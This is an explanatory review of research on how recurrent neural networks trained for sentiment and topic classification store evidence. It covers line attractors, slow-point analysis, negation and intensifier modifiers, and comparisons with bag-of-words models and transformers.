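The study covers four kinds of recurrent network. In the simplest, the vanilla network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous state and the current input and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. The other three have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, that set how much of its old value a unit keeps. The update gate network (UGRNN) has one gate per unit, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two, and the LSTM has three plus a separate memory cell. Gates make a long memory easy to build, because a unit whose gate keeps almost all of its value at each step can hold that value without relying on other units. A vanilla network has to balance its recurrent weights to do the same, much like the eye-position circuit in Seung's model.

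Each kind learned to classify text from three datasets:

- Yelp, with 500,000 user reviews
- IMDB, with 50,000 film reviews that are strongly positive or strongly negative
- the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 11,855 single sentences from film reviews

For each of these twelve combinations, the researchers analysed the networks that scored best on held-out validation data. Their results therefore describe successful networks and don't show how often training produces the same mechanism. The study uses an LSTM trained on Yelp as its detailed example throughout.

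The classifiers described above are recurrent networks, but most language models are now transformers, which don't carry a fixed-length list of numbers from word to word. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats a transformer that generates text as a dynamical system whose state is the whole text so far, so the state grows with every token. A recurrent classifier must fit everything it will need later into a state of constant size, which makes a running total useful. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that transformers also represent sentiment mostly along one direction, but store summaries of it at particular tokens, such as commas and names, and use these later. When they removed the sentiment direction from a model's activity, its above-chance accuracy on the Stanford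 sentences fell by 76 percent. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that drop. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction captures all of sentiment. A single direction thus at least approximates sentiment in transformers too, but the running total that moves along a line of slow points is a finding about recurrent networks.

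### Four predictions

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first recorded the hidden states of the Yelp LSTM on 1,000 test reviews and applied principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The top two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance. The states of untrained networks on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training.

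Directions that account for little of the variance can still be important. In a later study of a GRU, the directions that handle phrases such as "not bad" lay outside the top two components.

Plotted in the top two dimensions, the state starts near the middle and drifts towards one end during a positive review and towards the other during a negative one. Neutral words hardly move it. This looks like a line attractor, but a network with two point attractors, one for each answer, could produce a similar picture if it approached them slowly enough. The researchers therefore worked out what else should hold if the network really has an approximate line attractor:

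1. The fixed points lie along a roughly one-dimensional curve, and the curve runs in the direction that the readout measures.
2. Every fixed point is attracting and marginally stable. Without input, the state quickly settles at the nearest one and then stays there.
3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words push the state to opposite sides, so that a linear boundary can separate their effects.
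4. The network stores these pushes as movement along the curve.

### Finding the line

The search minimised the usual q, except that the researchers divided by the number of units, N, so that the size of the network would not affect the threshold:

q = (1/N) |h − F(h, 0)|²

They kept points with q below 10⁻⁸, where a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. Other thresholds gave similar results. They collected about 500 points for each network, starting from states the network had visited while processing reviews.

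The fixed points lie along a curve. The researchers fitted principal components to the network's states, but the top components also captured nearly all the variation among the fixed points, so the curve runs through the region that the network uses. A second method, locally linear embedding, works in the full state space and describes each point by its relation to its neighbours. It gave every point a single coordinate between −1 and 1, which matched the point's position on the curve. The main axis of the curve, m, was aligned with the readout weights, so moving along the curve changes the network's output.

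The curved arrangement of the points must come largely from the dynamics, because the visited states where the search started spread over two or three dimensions, while the points that the optimiser reached from them form something much closer to a line. However, how far the points extend along the curve does depend on where the search started.

To test whether the network's state settles, the researchers started it from states chosen at random from those it had visited and ran it with no input. They measured the relative speed, |h(t+1) − h(t)| / |h(t)|. In every run it approached zero within a few steps, and often it was low from the start. The network is therefore close to a slow point most of the time, as a linear approximation requires. The test does not show where the state stops, so distinguishing a line of stopping points from a few separate ones also requires the curve of fixed points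 and the eigenvalues along it.

The researchers checked that setting the input to zero was harmless by linearising around the average of all the word vectors instead. This average is almost zero, with a length below 0.008, and the results were the same. That supports using zero input, although the average counts every word in the vocabulary equally and would differ from the average of running text, where a few common words make up much of the total.

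*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to tasks with more classes. It counts a state as fixed if the state stays approximately still for about the length of an average text in the task.

### One word's path through the network

Suppose the state is resting at a point h* on the line when the word "delicious" arrives. The network receives it as a vector x. Near h*, the update is approximately

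Δh(t) = J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

where Δh is the displacement from h*, J_rec is the Jacobian with respect to the state, and J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input. In a linear system the effects of separate inputs simply add, so it is possible to follow "delicious" alone and ignore the words around it. After k further steps, its effect on the state is

(J_rec)^k J_inp x = Σₐ λₐ^k (ℓₐ · J_inp x) rₐ

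This is the same sum as for the two-unit memory, with left eigenvectors ℓₐ and right eigenvectors rₐ, except that J_inp x replaces x, because a trained network first has to convert a word into a change of state.

That conversion is the immediate effect, J_inp x. The researchers computed it for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, taking each word's valence from the weights of a separate, simpler classifier trained on the same task. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions, and neutral words have much smaller effects. This shows that two very different kinds of classifier agree about which words matter, but it is weaker evidence about words of middling strength, on which they may agree less.

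Most of the immediate effect soon fades. What the network keeps for a long time depends on the slowest direction, the one whose eigenvalue λ₁ is closest to 1. The quantity

ℓ₁ · J_inp x

is the input projection, a single number that measures how much of the word's immediate effect enters long-term storage. For neutral words it was close to zero. For positive and negative words it was large and had opposite signs, and this held at fixed points all along the line. The last part matters a good deal. If "delicious" counted for much more at the positive end of the line than at the negative end, its contribution would depend on the reviews' earlier words, and the state would no longer be a simple total.

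The network stores that amount along the right eigenvector r₁, so if the line holds the total, r₁ should point along it. The researchers found a strong overlap between r₁ and the axis m across the fixed points, compared with random vectors of the same dimension as the hidden state. That baseline is easy to beat, because in 200 dimensions a random unit vector typically has an overlap of only about 0.07 with any given direction. Random vectors confined to three dimensions would typically reach 0.58. Since the network's states mostly occupy two or three dimensions, drawing the random vectors from those dimensions would have made a stricter test. Still, the plots show r₁ following the curve at one fixed point after another, which would be unlikely if the two were unrelated.

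Finally, the readout multiplies the state by its weights w. The word's lasting contribution to the network's answer, k steps later, is therefore

(w · r₁) λ₁^k (ℓ₁ · J_inp x)

The first factor measures how well the readout picks up movement along the line, the second describes how the memory fades, and the third is the input projection.

A network with small input projections can make up for them with larger readout weights, so projections from different networks aren't directly comparable. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues submitted the study to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer noticed that the LSTM beat the vanilla network on the Stanford sentences even though their input projections suggested the opposite order. Differences in readout weights may explain this. The same reviewer pointed out that the networks also differ in how cleanly their projections separate positive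 from negative words, with the LSTM trained on IMDB as an example. The mechanism is similar across networks, but its quality varies, and the study does not explain how that variation affects accuracy.

A word also affects the answer in ways other than its contribution through r₁. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, fed single words to a GRU trained on Yelp and followed its output. A word's effect on the output starts high and falls over about 50 tokens to a steady level, which is what the network has stored on the line. The extra effect at the start comes from other directions that also affect the readout but fade sooner.

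### How much of the first word survives

Nearly all the eigenvalues at the fixed points have magnitudes below 1. Most are far enough below 1 that activity along their directions decays quickly, but a few are close to 1. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, though this ranges from hundreds to thousands depending on the position along the line. The next two directions have time constants of about 100 tokens.

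An average Yelp review has about 175 words. If an effect decays with time constant τ, the share that remains after k tokens is e^(−k/τ).

| Tokens since the word | τ = 1,000 | τ = 100 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 175 | 84% | 17% | below 0.00001% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | effectively 0 |
| 1,000 | 37% | below 0.01% | effectively 0 |

By the end of an average review, the first word keeps about 84 percent of its effect along the slowest direction and about 17 percent along the next two. It has no effect left along directions with a time constant of 10 tokens.

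If the network retains 84 percent of a word's effect by the end of a review, it comes close to adding up the whole review, but if it retains only 17 percent, its output depends mostly on the ending. Suppose a review opens with a positive word and closes, 175 tokens later, with an equally strong negative word, with only neutral words in between. A perfect integrator would end at zero. With a time constant of 1,000, the network ends at 0.84 − 1 = −0.16 times the strength of one word, and two positive words at the start would make the result positive. With a time constant of 100, it ends at −0.83, and it would take six positive words at the start to outweigh the negative word at the end.

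The slowest direction therefore comes close to a true sum for a review of ordinary length, but in a 1,000-word review the opening counts only about a third as much as the ending. The researchers focused on this direction but noted that several slow directions probably contribute to the network's performance. The two with time constants of about 100 tokens are slow enough to cover a few sentences, and any contribution they make to the readout gives recent words extra weight.

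### Where the linear account fails

The arithmetic above relies on a linear approximation. To check its accuracy, the researchers computed the next state twice at each step of a test review, once with the full LSTM and once with the linear equation at the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by about 10 percent of the length of the state vector.

The error is small relative to the whole state, but it may not be small relative to the change that a word makes. If the state has length 10, an error of 10 percent has length 1, and a single word may well move the state by less than that. The error would then be larger than the effect the equation is supposed to describe. Comparing the error with the size of each step would have been more informative.

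When the linear version runs alone, its errors accumulate and it classifies reviews much less accurately. Errors along the slowest direction do the most harm. If the approximation makes the same small error e along that direction at every step, and the time constant is 1,000 tokens, the accumulated error reaches about 161e by the end of a 175-word review. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, but the total is still typically about 12e. Along a direction with a time constant of two tokens, even a constant error never accumulates to more than about 2.5e.

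The failure does not mean that sentiment classification needs strongly nonlinear dynamics, since a linear model that the researchers trained on the task from the start was only about 3 percent less accurate than the LSTM. The errors come from replacing a trained nonlinear network with a linear copy, especially a single copy for the whole line. Smith and colleagues' joint training reduces such errors, but they did not test it on sentiment.

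One network, the vanilla network trained on Yelp, did not fit the pattern. It has an unstable oscillation, visible in the distribution of its hidden states, which the researchers describe as another solution to the task. It classified 92.96 percent of the test reviews correctly, two to three points below the gated networks. Training usually produced a line attractor in this study, but a network can do reasonably well at the task without a clean one.

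The study also lacks an experiment that removes the slowest direction from a running network and measures how much accuracy it loses, as Tigges and colleagues later did with the sentiment direction in transformers. Instead, it infers the mechanism from how the parts fit together: words push the state in the right directions, the slowest left eigenvector picks up those pushes, the matching right eigenvector runs along the line, and the line is aligned with the readout. It seems very likely that a network with this arrangement uses it, but the arrangement does not show how much of the network's accuracy comes from the total. The best evidence for that is a comparison with a much simpler model.

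### Comparison with a bag of words

A bag-of-words model gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and adds a constant b:

answer = b + Σ β(word)

The order of the words makes no difference. An ideal version of the line attractor gives the same formula. If λ₁ is exactly 1 and the input projections are the same everywhere on the line, then every occurrence of a word adds the same amount to the answer, namely

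β(word) = (w · r₁)(ℓ₁ · J_inp x)

A recurrent network that only added up words along a perfect line attractor could compute only what a bag-of-words model can. Allowing for differences in training, the bag-of-words model's accuracy is therefore roughly the best that addition alone can achieve, and any further accuracy in a recurrent network must come from something other than addition.

| Test accuracy (%) | Bag of words | Vanilla | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
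|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 2019 | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.67 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
| IMDB, 2019 | 88.53 | 87.08 | 87.96 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Stanford sentences, 2019 | 79.74 | 78.09 | 77.74 | 80.25 | 80.09 |
| IMDB, 2020 | 89.47 | 89.55 | 89.43 | 89.63 | 91.59 |

In the 2019 results, the bag-of-words model beats every recurrent network on IMDB, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The standard IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so chance variation in each score is only about 0.2 points and probably doesn't explain most of these gaps. On the Stanford sentences, the GRU and the LSTM lead by half a point or less, which means little on such a small dataset, and the other two networks trail by about two points. The vanilla network scores below the bag of words on all three datasets. The gated networks have a clear advantage only on Yelp, where they lead by 1.7 to 2.5 points.

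On IMDB, the recurrent networks did no better than a sum of word weights, so a mechanism that adds up word weights could account for all of their performance. But this also means that these networks were not especially good classifiers, and a finding about them might not carry over to better ones.

The 2020 figures from Maheswaranathan and Sussillo reduce that worry without removing it. Their bag-of-words model also improved, to 89.47 percent, and three of the four recurrent networks came within 0.2 points of it. Only the LSTM did clearly better, by about two points. Recurrent networks can therefore overcome the 2019 deficit on IMDB, which probably had something to do with how well the researchers had trained them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports accuracies of 91 to 96 percent on IMDB for twelve large language models that received only an instruction and the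 review. Those models tend to fail on the same reviews, some of them sarcastic or ambiguous, so part of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

On Yelp, the best network, a GRU, makes about 37 percent fewer errors than the bag-of-words model, misclassifying 4.16 percent of the reviews rather than 6.63 percent. A sum of fixed word weights can't produce that improvement. Small departures from perfect addition, such as the extra weight on recent words, might account for a little of it, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks also had a mechanism for pairs of words like "not bad" that their analysis had not found.

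A 2020 experiment by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo supports the idea that these networks classify sentiment by adding up positive and negative words. They shuffled the words of each Yelp test review and gave the scrambled text to networks trained on normal text. Shuffling keeps the same words in the sum but removes almost all other information. The GRU's accuracy fell by about four points, to around the level of the bag-of-words model, while the vanilla network's accuracy hardly changed.

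## How the networks handle negation and emphasis

A network that only adds up word weights cannot get both "not good" and "not bad" right. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the total, "bad" subtracts 1 and "not" adds a fixed amount c. Then "not good" comes out negative only if c is below −1, and "not bad" comes out positive only if c is above 1, so no value of c works for both. Changing the weights of "good" and "bad" doesn't help as long as one is positive and the other negative.

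The linear account of the line attractor has the same limitation, because near a fixed point a word's immediate effect, J_inp x, is the same whichever word came before. If a network handles "not bad" correctly, its input Jacobian, J_inp, must change after the word "not".

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) had already found some evidence that trained networks combine words in this way. In *Beyond Word Importance*, they split an LSTM's output into contributions from different phrases. They then subtracted the separate scores of the negation and the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The remainder clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". The LSTM had therefore learned some form of negation, but the scores do not show how its hidden state produces it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the mechanism in the dynamics.

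### A toy language with two modifiers

The researchers began with an artificial language in which they knew the correct effect of every word. Its ordinary words have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, for example "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". The modifier "extremely" doubles the valence of the next word, and "not" reverses the valence of the next four. Each review is 50 words in random order, except that "extremely" never appears twice in a row and a second "not" never comes within four words of the first. The researchers trained a GRU to output the correct running total of valence after every word, whereas a network trained on real reviews gets only one label per review.

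The trained network has a line of slow points, and positive and negative words move the state along it. Negating and emphasizing words push the state off the line, into a region where the input Jacobian, J_inp, is different, so the next word has a different effect. To test this explanation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed J_inp at the displaced state and used it to predict how much the next word would change the output. The predicted change was about 92 percent of the change in the full network.

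The displacement also has to end at the right time. How long it lasts depends on the eigenvalues at the nearest fixed point, excluding the one close to 1, whose direction stores the total. "Extremely" pushes the state mainly along a direction that decays very fast, so the displacement affects the next word and is gone by the word after that.

"Not" pushes the state mainly into a pair of directions with complex eigenvalues, so the state oscillates as it returns to the line. A pair probably works better than a single eigenvalue because "not" should keep its full effect for four words and then stop, whereas the decay from a single eigenvalue is steepest at the start. A pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 0.7 that turns the state by 30 degrees per step can produce the sequence 1, 1, 0.72, 0.39, 0.11, −0.05. A single eigenvalue that also reaches 0.39 after three steps gives 1, 0.73, 0.53, 0.39,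 0.28, 0.20, which falls sooner and lingers longer. Neither sequence stays at full strength for four words and then drops to zero, so the network's nonlinearity must account for the difference.

When the researchers then removed the fast direction from the displaced state, "extremely" no longer changed the effect of "bad". When they removed the oscillating pair, "not" no longer reversed the effect of a "bad" that came a few neutral words later. This is strong evidence that the toy network uses these directions, although the researchers show the result for only one valence word.

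### A sentence worked word by word

A much smaller model with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. It has three variables: a total, an emphasis variable e and a negation variable n. A word with valence v changes the total by

v × (1 + e − n)

using the values of e and n that earlier words have left behind. "Extremely" sets e to 1, and the next word returns it to 0. "Not" sets n to 2, and every later word reduces n to 80 percent of its previous value, which gives a time constant of about 4.5 words. The total itself doesn't decay. With "good" at +1, "bad" at −1 and every other word at 0, the model processes "extremely good food, not bad service" like this:

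| Word | Valence | Multiplier (1 + e − n) | Change in total | Total | e afterwards | n afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| good | +1 | 2 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| service | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.28 |

This model ends at 3, whereas a plain tally would end at 0 because "good" and "bad" cancel. The model has one slow variable, which stores valence, and two fast ones, which set how the next words count. The fast variables affect the total only if a word with a valence arrives before they decay, so "not" followed only by neutral words would leave the total unchanged.

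The model also multiplies a state variable by the input, which a linear network cannot do. GRUs and LSTMs can do this easily because their gates multiply one quantity by another.

### Finding the modifiers in real reviews

In a network trained on real reviews, nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them in their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they placed the state at a point on the line, fed in the word, and calculated how much J_inp changed. They measured the change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the matrix's entries.

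Most words changed J_inp very little, but a few changed it a lot. These include "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with some that few people would call modifiers, such as "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The researchers kept every word with a change above 0.1. They call this threshold arbitrary but say the results are not particularly sensitive to it.

They calculated how each modifier changes the effects of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words on the output. "The" changes almost nothing. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" moves both groups the other way.

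Nearly all the modifiers push the state into the same plane. After removing movement along the line, the researchers found that two directions captured 96.2 percent of the variance among the displaced states. Negators and intensifiers lie on opposite sides of the plane. The change in J_inp is nearly proportional to the displacement. A model that gives each direction a fixed pattern of change, scaled by how far the state has moved in that direction, reproduces 83 percent of the variation in J_inp with one direction, 96 percent with two and 98 percent with three.

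They then removed three such directions from the state at every step of every test review. Accuracy fell by about four points, roughly as much as when they shuffled the words, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect. In example sentences the network still added up valence but ignored "not" and "extremely". This experiment is better evidence than the geometry alone because it changes the running network. The drop is also larger than the GRU's lead over the bag-of-words model, so without its modifiers the GRU's total is probably a slightly worse classifier than a model trained to work by addition alone.

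### How long the effects last

When only padding follows a modifier, the state returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps. The average time constants are 2.6 tokens along the first direction in the plane and 4.3 along the second, compared with roughly 1,000 for the slowest direction in the Yelp LSTM of 2019. The paper describes the effects as lasting "tens of tokens" at one point and "a few words" in its discussion, and the latter fits the measurements better. With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, about 39 percent of a displacement remains after four tokens, 10 percent after ten and 1 percent after twenty.

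The two directions change the effects of most words in similar ways, so they seem to differ mainly in speed. "Stars" is an exception, because its effect changes along the fast direction but not the slow one. "Zero" and "five" push the state only along the fast direction. This suits phrases like "zero stars", in which the number matters only for the next word.

A window of a few words agrees with some studies of human language. Strohm and Klinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, tested ways to find which emotion words a modifier applies to in tweets. The simplest method, which counts only the next two words and stops early at punctuation or a word like "but", worked best. They had expected a longer window because an earlier Twitter study had found an average of 3.8 words for negation.

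But the scope of a negation depends on grammar as well as distance. Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a review of the field, notes that many systems extend a negation to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. In the invented example, n is still 1.28 after "service". If the text continued with "good prices", the model would multiply "good" by −0.28 and lower the total, even though the negation ended with the previous phrase. A trained network could avoid this error if commas and full stops pushed its state back to the line. The decay measurements used padding after each modifier, so they don't show whether punctuation has this effect.

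### The start and end of a review

The GRU starts each review in a learned initial state, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find far from the line attractor. This state acts like an intensifier, as though the network had just read "extremely", so words at the start of a review count for more until the displacement from the line decays. When the researchers removed this displacement from the initial state, test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Removing the state's component in a random plane made no difference.

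Words near the end also get extra weight, but for a different reason. Part of their effect on the output is short-lived and has not yet faded when the review ends. This part comes mainly from two directions with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. Adding 50 padding tokens to every review, which gives it time to fade, lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points on the test set (20 reviews) and 0.2 points on the training set (1,000 reviews). The test-set drop is too small to mean much, but the training-set drop is harder to dismiss.

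So the network has two kinds of fast directions. One kind changes how much later words count, and the other adds directly to the output for a short time.

### How much accuracy the mechanism explains

To find out how much these effects matter, the researchers added them to a bag-of-words model. The new model still sums a weight for each word, but each of 400 modifiers also adds a term that decays exponentially over the following words. In the simplest version, a modifier multiplies the usual weights of those words. In a more flexible version, every word has separate weights that count only after a modifier. Other terms cover the start and end of the review.

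| Model | Yelp accuracy (%) | Share of the GRU's lead on Yelp | IMDB accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 0% | 89.47 |
| With start and end effects | 94.37 | 35% | 89.60 |
| With modifiers that scale the usual weights | 94.76 | 52% | 89.90 |
| With modifiers and separate weights | 95.40 | 81% | 90.68 |
| With separate weights and start and end effects | 95.63 | 91% | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 100% | 89.63 |

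On Yelp, the full model closes 2.06 points of the 2.27-point gap between the bag of words and the GRU. Some of that gain could come from its size, since it has six weights for each of about 90,000 words. But the version that only scales the usual weights closes half the gap with just 800 added parameters, a strength and a time constant for each modifier. Adding start and end effects to a model that already has modifiers gains 0.23 points, close to the 0.22 points that the GRU lost in the two experiments on those effects.

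The IMDB results are less clear because the GRU has almost no lead to explain. The full model does better than every recurrent network except the LSTM and makes up about 60 percent of the LSTM's lead.

The augmented model shows that short-lived modifiers are enough to explain most of the GRU's advantage on Yelp, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. Removing the modifier directions shows that the GRU needs them.

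The gain from separate weights suggests that negation does not simply multiply a word's valence by a fixed number. Human ratings support this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, had people compare words and phrases, and turned their choices into scores from −1 to 1. Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.93 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.79. For strongly positive or negative words, the shift was much smaller than a full reversal would require. Negation also had very different effects on words with similar scores. "Good", "easy" and "better" all score between 0.49 and 0.60, but "never good" scores −0.54, "never easy" −0.11 and "never better" +0.67. The toy language's clean reversal is therefore a useful simplification of something much less regular.

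### Other kinds of network

All three gated networks handle modifiers, and the LSTM has a plane of modifiers much like the GRU's. The vanilla network has no clear plane and responds to "awesome" almost the same way with or without "not" before it. In theory, vanilla networks could implement the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that they are hard to train.

Transformers can link "not" to the word it negates without carrying a decaying state from one word to the next. Tigges and colleagues found that negation flips a word's position along the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, an early language model, but they did not work out how. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studHied two larger models on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, carries "not"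 to the negated word, and later layers build a representation of the whole phrase. The models also suppress the negated idea, but this has a smaller effect.

This arrangement is not reliable either. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers that were right for the ordinary question stayed the same when the question was negated. The questions were factual, logical and visual, so the figures don't measure how often the models misjudge a negated opinion.

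### Cases the analysis leaves open

The researchers searched for modifiers from a single point on the line. In the 2019 study, ordinary words had similar effects all along the line, but nobody has shown the same for modifiers. "Not" might work differently in a review that is already very negative.

Combinations of modifiers are another gap. "Not" and "very" push the GRU's state to opposite sides of the plane, so if their displacements simply added, they would partly cancel, and "not very good" would be a weaker negation than "not good". But Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that "not very" lowers the scores of positive words by 0.96 on average, the same as "not". If the GRU reproduces this, "very" must have a different effect after "not". "Never better" poses a similar problem. If "never" and "not" push the state in exactly the same direction, they change the effects of all words in the same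 proportions, and the network cannot treat "never better" as praise and "not better" as criticism.

The mechanism also works only forwards, because a change in J_inp affects only later words. By the time the network reads "not" in "Good? Not at all", it has already added "good" to the total. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expect a network that also reads the text backwards to have modifiers that act on earlier words.

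## Which tasks and networks produce line attractors

A network that chooses between two answers needs only one running total, and nearly all the sentiment classifiers in the 2019 study stored this total along a line of slow points. The line could come from the task, the type of network or the training method, and other studies have varied all three.

### Three topics and a triangle

Aitken and colleagues varied the task by giving networks more than two classes. They began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. A text belongs to the class whose evidence word occurs most often. With three classes, such as sports, business and world news, the trained networks store two numbers rather than three counts. More than 97 percent of the variance in their hidden states lies in two dimensions, and their slow points fill a triangle.

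The reason is the last step of the network, the softmax, which turns a score s for each class into a probability:

p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Adding the same amount to all three scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. If each evidence word adds 1 to the score of its class, the counts (4, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 2) both give sports a probability of about 91 percent. The network needs only the differences between the counts, and three counts have two independent differences.

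A small model shows how two numbers can track the evidence for three classes. Each evidence word moves the state by a fixed step, and the steps for the three classes point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for sports, (−0.5, 0.87) for business and (−0.5, −0.87) for world news. The readout's weight vector for each class equals that class's step.

| Sports, business and world words so far | State | Sports score | Business score | World score |
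|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5, 2, 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4, 3, 1 | (2, 1.73) | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Reading one word of each class returns the state to where it was, because the three steps add up to zero. If a text has one more word of one class than of another, the first class's score is always 1.5 points higher. The states that a text of a given length can reach form a triangle, and each corner is the state reached by a text made up entirely of one class's words, such as sports words.

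The state has to stay still between evidence words wherever it is, so the network needs slow points all over the triangle, each with two slow directions. Networks trained on real news articles have this arrangement. Two directions hold activity for about as long as an average article, while the others lose it within a few tokens. A word like "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner by roughly the same amount everywhere in the triangle, and most words hardly move it.

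With N classes, the same reasoning gives N − 1 numbers and a shape called a simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two classes (as in the sentiment networks), a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Aitken and colleagues tested the artificial language with up to ten classes, and N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95 percent of the variance each time.

### Classes that are related

The number of classes does not always determine the attractor's dimension. Networks trained to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews, from one to five stars, use two dimensions, which Aitken and colleagues interpret roughly as sentiment and intensity. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, and five points on a single scale from bad to good would need one.

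In the artificial version of the task, a network needs more than a sentiment total to predict the star rating. "Awesome" has a sentiment of 2 and an intensity of 1, while "good" has a sentiment of 1 and an intensity of −0.5. Two uses of "good" add up to (2, −1), which counts as a four-star review, but a single "awesome" gives (2, 1), which counts as five stars. A network that kept only the sentiment total could not tell these reviews apart. "Okay", at (0, −2), is evidence for three stars. A simpler artificial language with only a sentiment score was a worse match for the networks trained on real reviews.

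The researchers could predict these shapes without training a network. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and measured the effective number of dimensions in the table of counts. The table had two effective dimensions both for three news topics and for star ratings. This is good evidence that the shape comes from the task and its data.

When labels exclude each other, the softmax lets a network store one fewer total than there are labels. When several labels can apply at once, the overall amount of evidence also matters, so the network needs a total for each label. In one experiment, networks read Reddit comments and decided separately whether each expressed admiration and whether it expressed approval. These two labels need two totals, so the slow points spread over a plane. In the artificial version of the task, they form a square. The networks store evidence about the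 emotions a text expresses in the same way as evidence about news topics.

With three emotion labels, networks trained on the artificial task formed a cube-shaped attractor, while those trained on real comments formed a nearly two-dimensional one. Aitken and colleagues suspect the real data were too unbalanced, since very few comments carried more than one label.

### How a training penalty changes the shape

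Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss. When Aitken and colleagues raised this penalty for the five-star task, the plane of slow points collapsed to a line and then to a single point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. On the line, the network kept one valence total, with different sections of the line representing different ratings. At the single point, no direction held activity for the length of a review. The networks still did better than chance, and the researchers could not explain how.

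A strong penalty also flattened the tetrahedron for four news topics into a square. Sports ended up opposite business in 26 of 30 runs and opposite science and technology in the other four. Words that count as evidence for sports tend to count against both business and science and technology, but more strongly against business. So the data largely determined which dimension the penalty removed.

A network can therefore form a line of slow points either because a two-class task requires nothing more, or because heavy regularisation has degraded a better solution to a five-class task.

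### Voice commands and flight queries

Two studies of intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants from a short request, found structures other than a simplex. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a set of voice commands with seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather. A simplex for seven classes has six dimensions, but the networks often used fewer without losing accuracy, and the number depended on network size.

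They then searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 visited states. Four networks gave these results:

| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Three to five stable points are too few to represent seven intents, but the states at the end of the commands form seven clear clusters, each aligned with the readout weights for its intent. At least some answers must therefore depend on where the state is when the command ends. After a long wait, the state would settle at one of the few stable points, and some intents could no longer be told apart. This doesn't matter for a request as short as "Play twenties on Groove Shark", which is only five words long.

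The search may also have been too strict to find a simplex. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues kept only points with q below 10⁻⁸, where the state moves at most about 0.00014 per word. In a network that Aitken and colleagues trained on three news topics, the state moves less than about 0.003 per word at the points in the triangle, a limit about 20 times higher. That is slow enough for articles that average 35 words. The state moves even more slowly in some parts of the triangle, mostly near the corners, so a search with a strict threshold might have found only a few isolated points there. Counts of stable points and saddles can't rule out that the same thing happened with the voice commands. Time constants along the slowest directions, or the speed of the state between the stable points, would help to settle the question.

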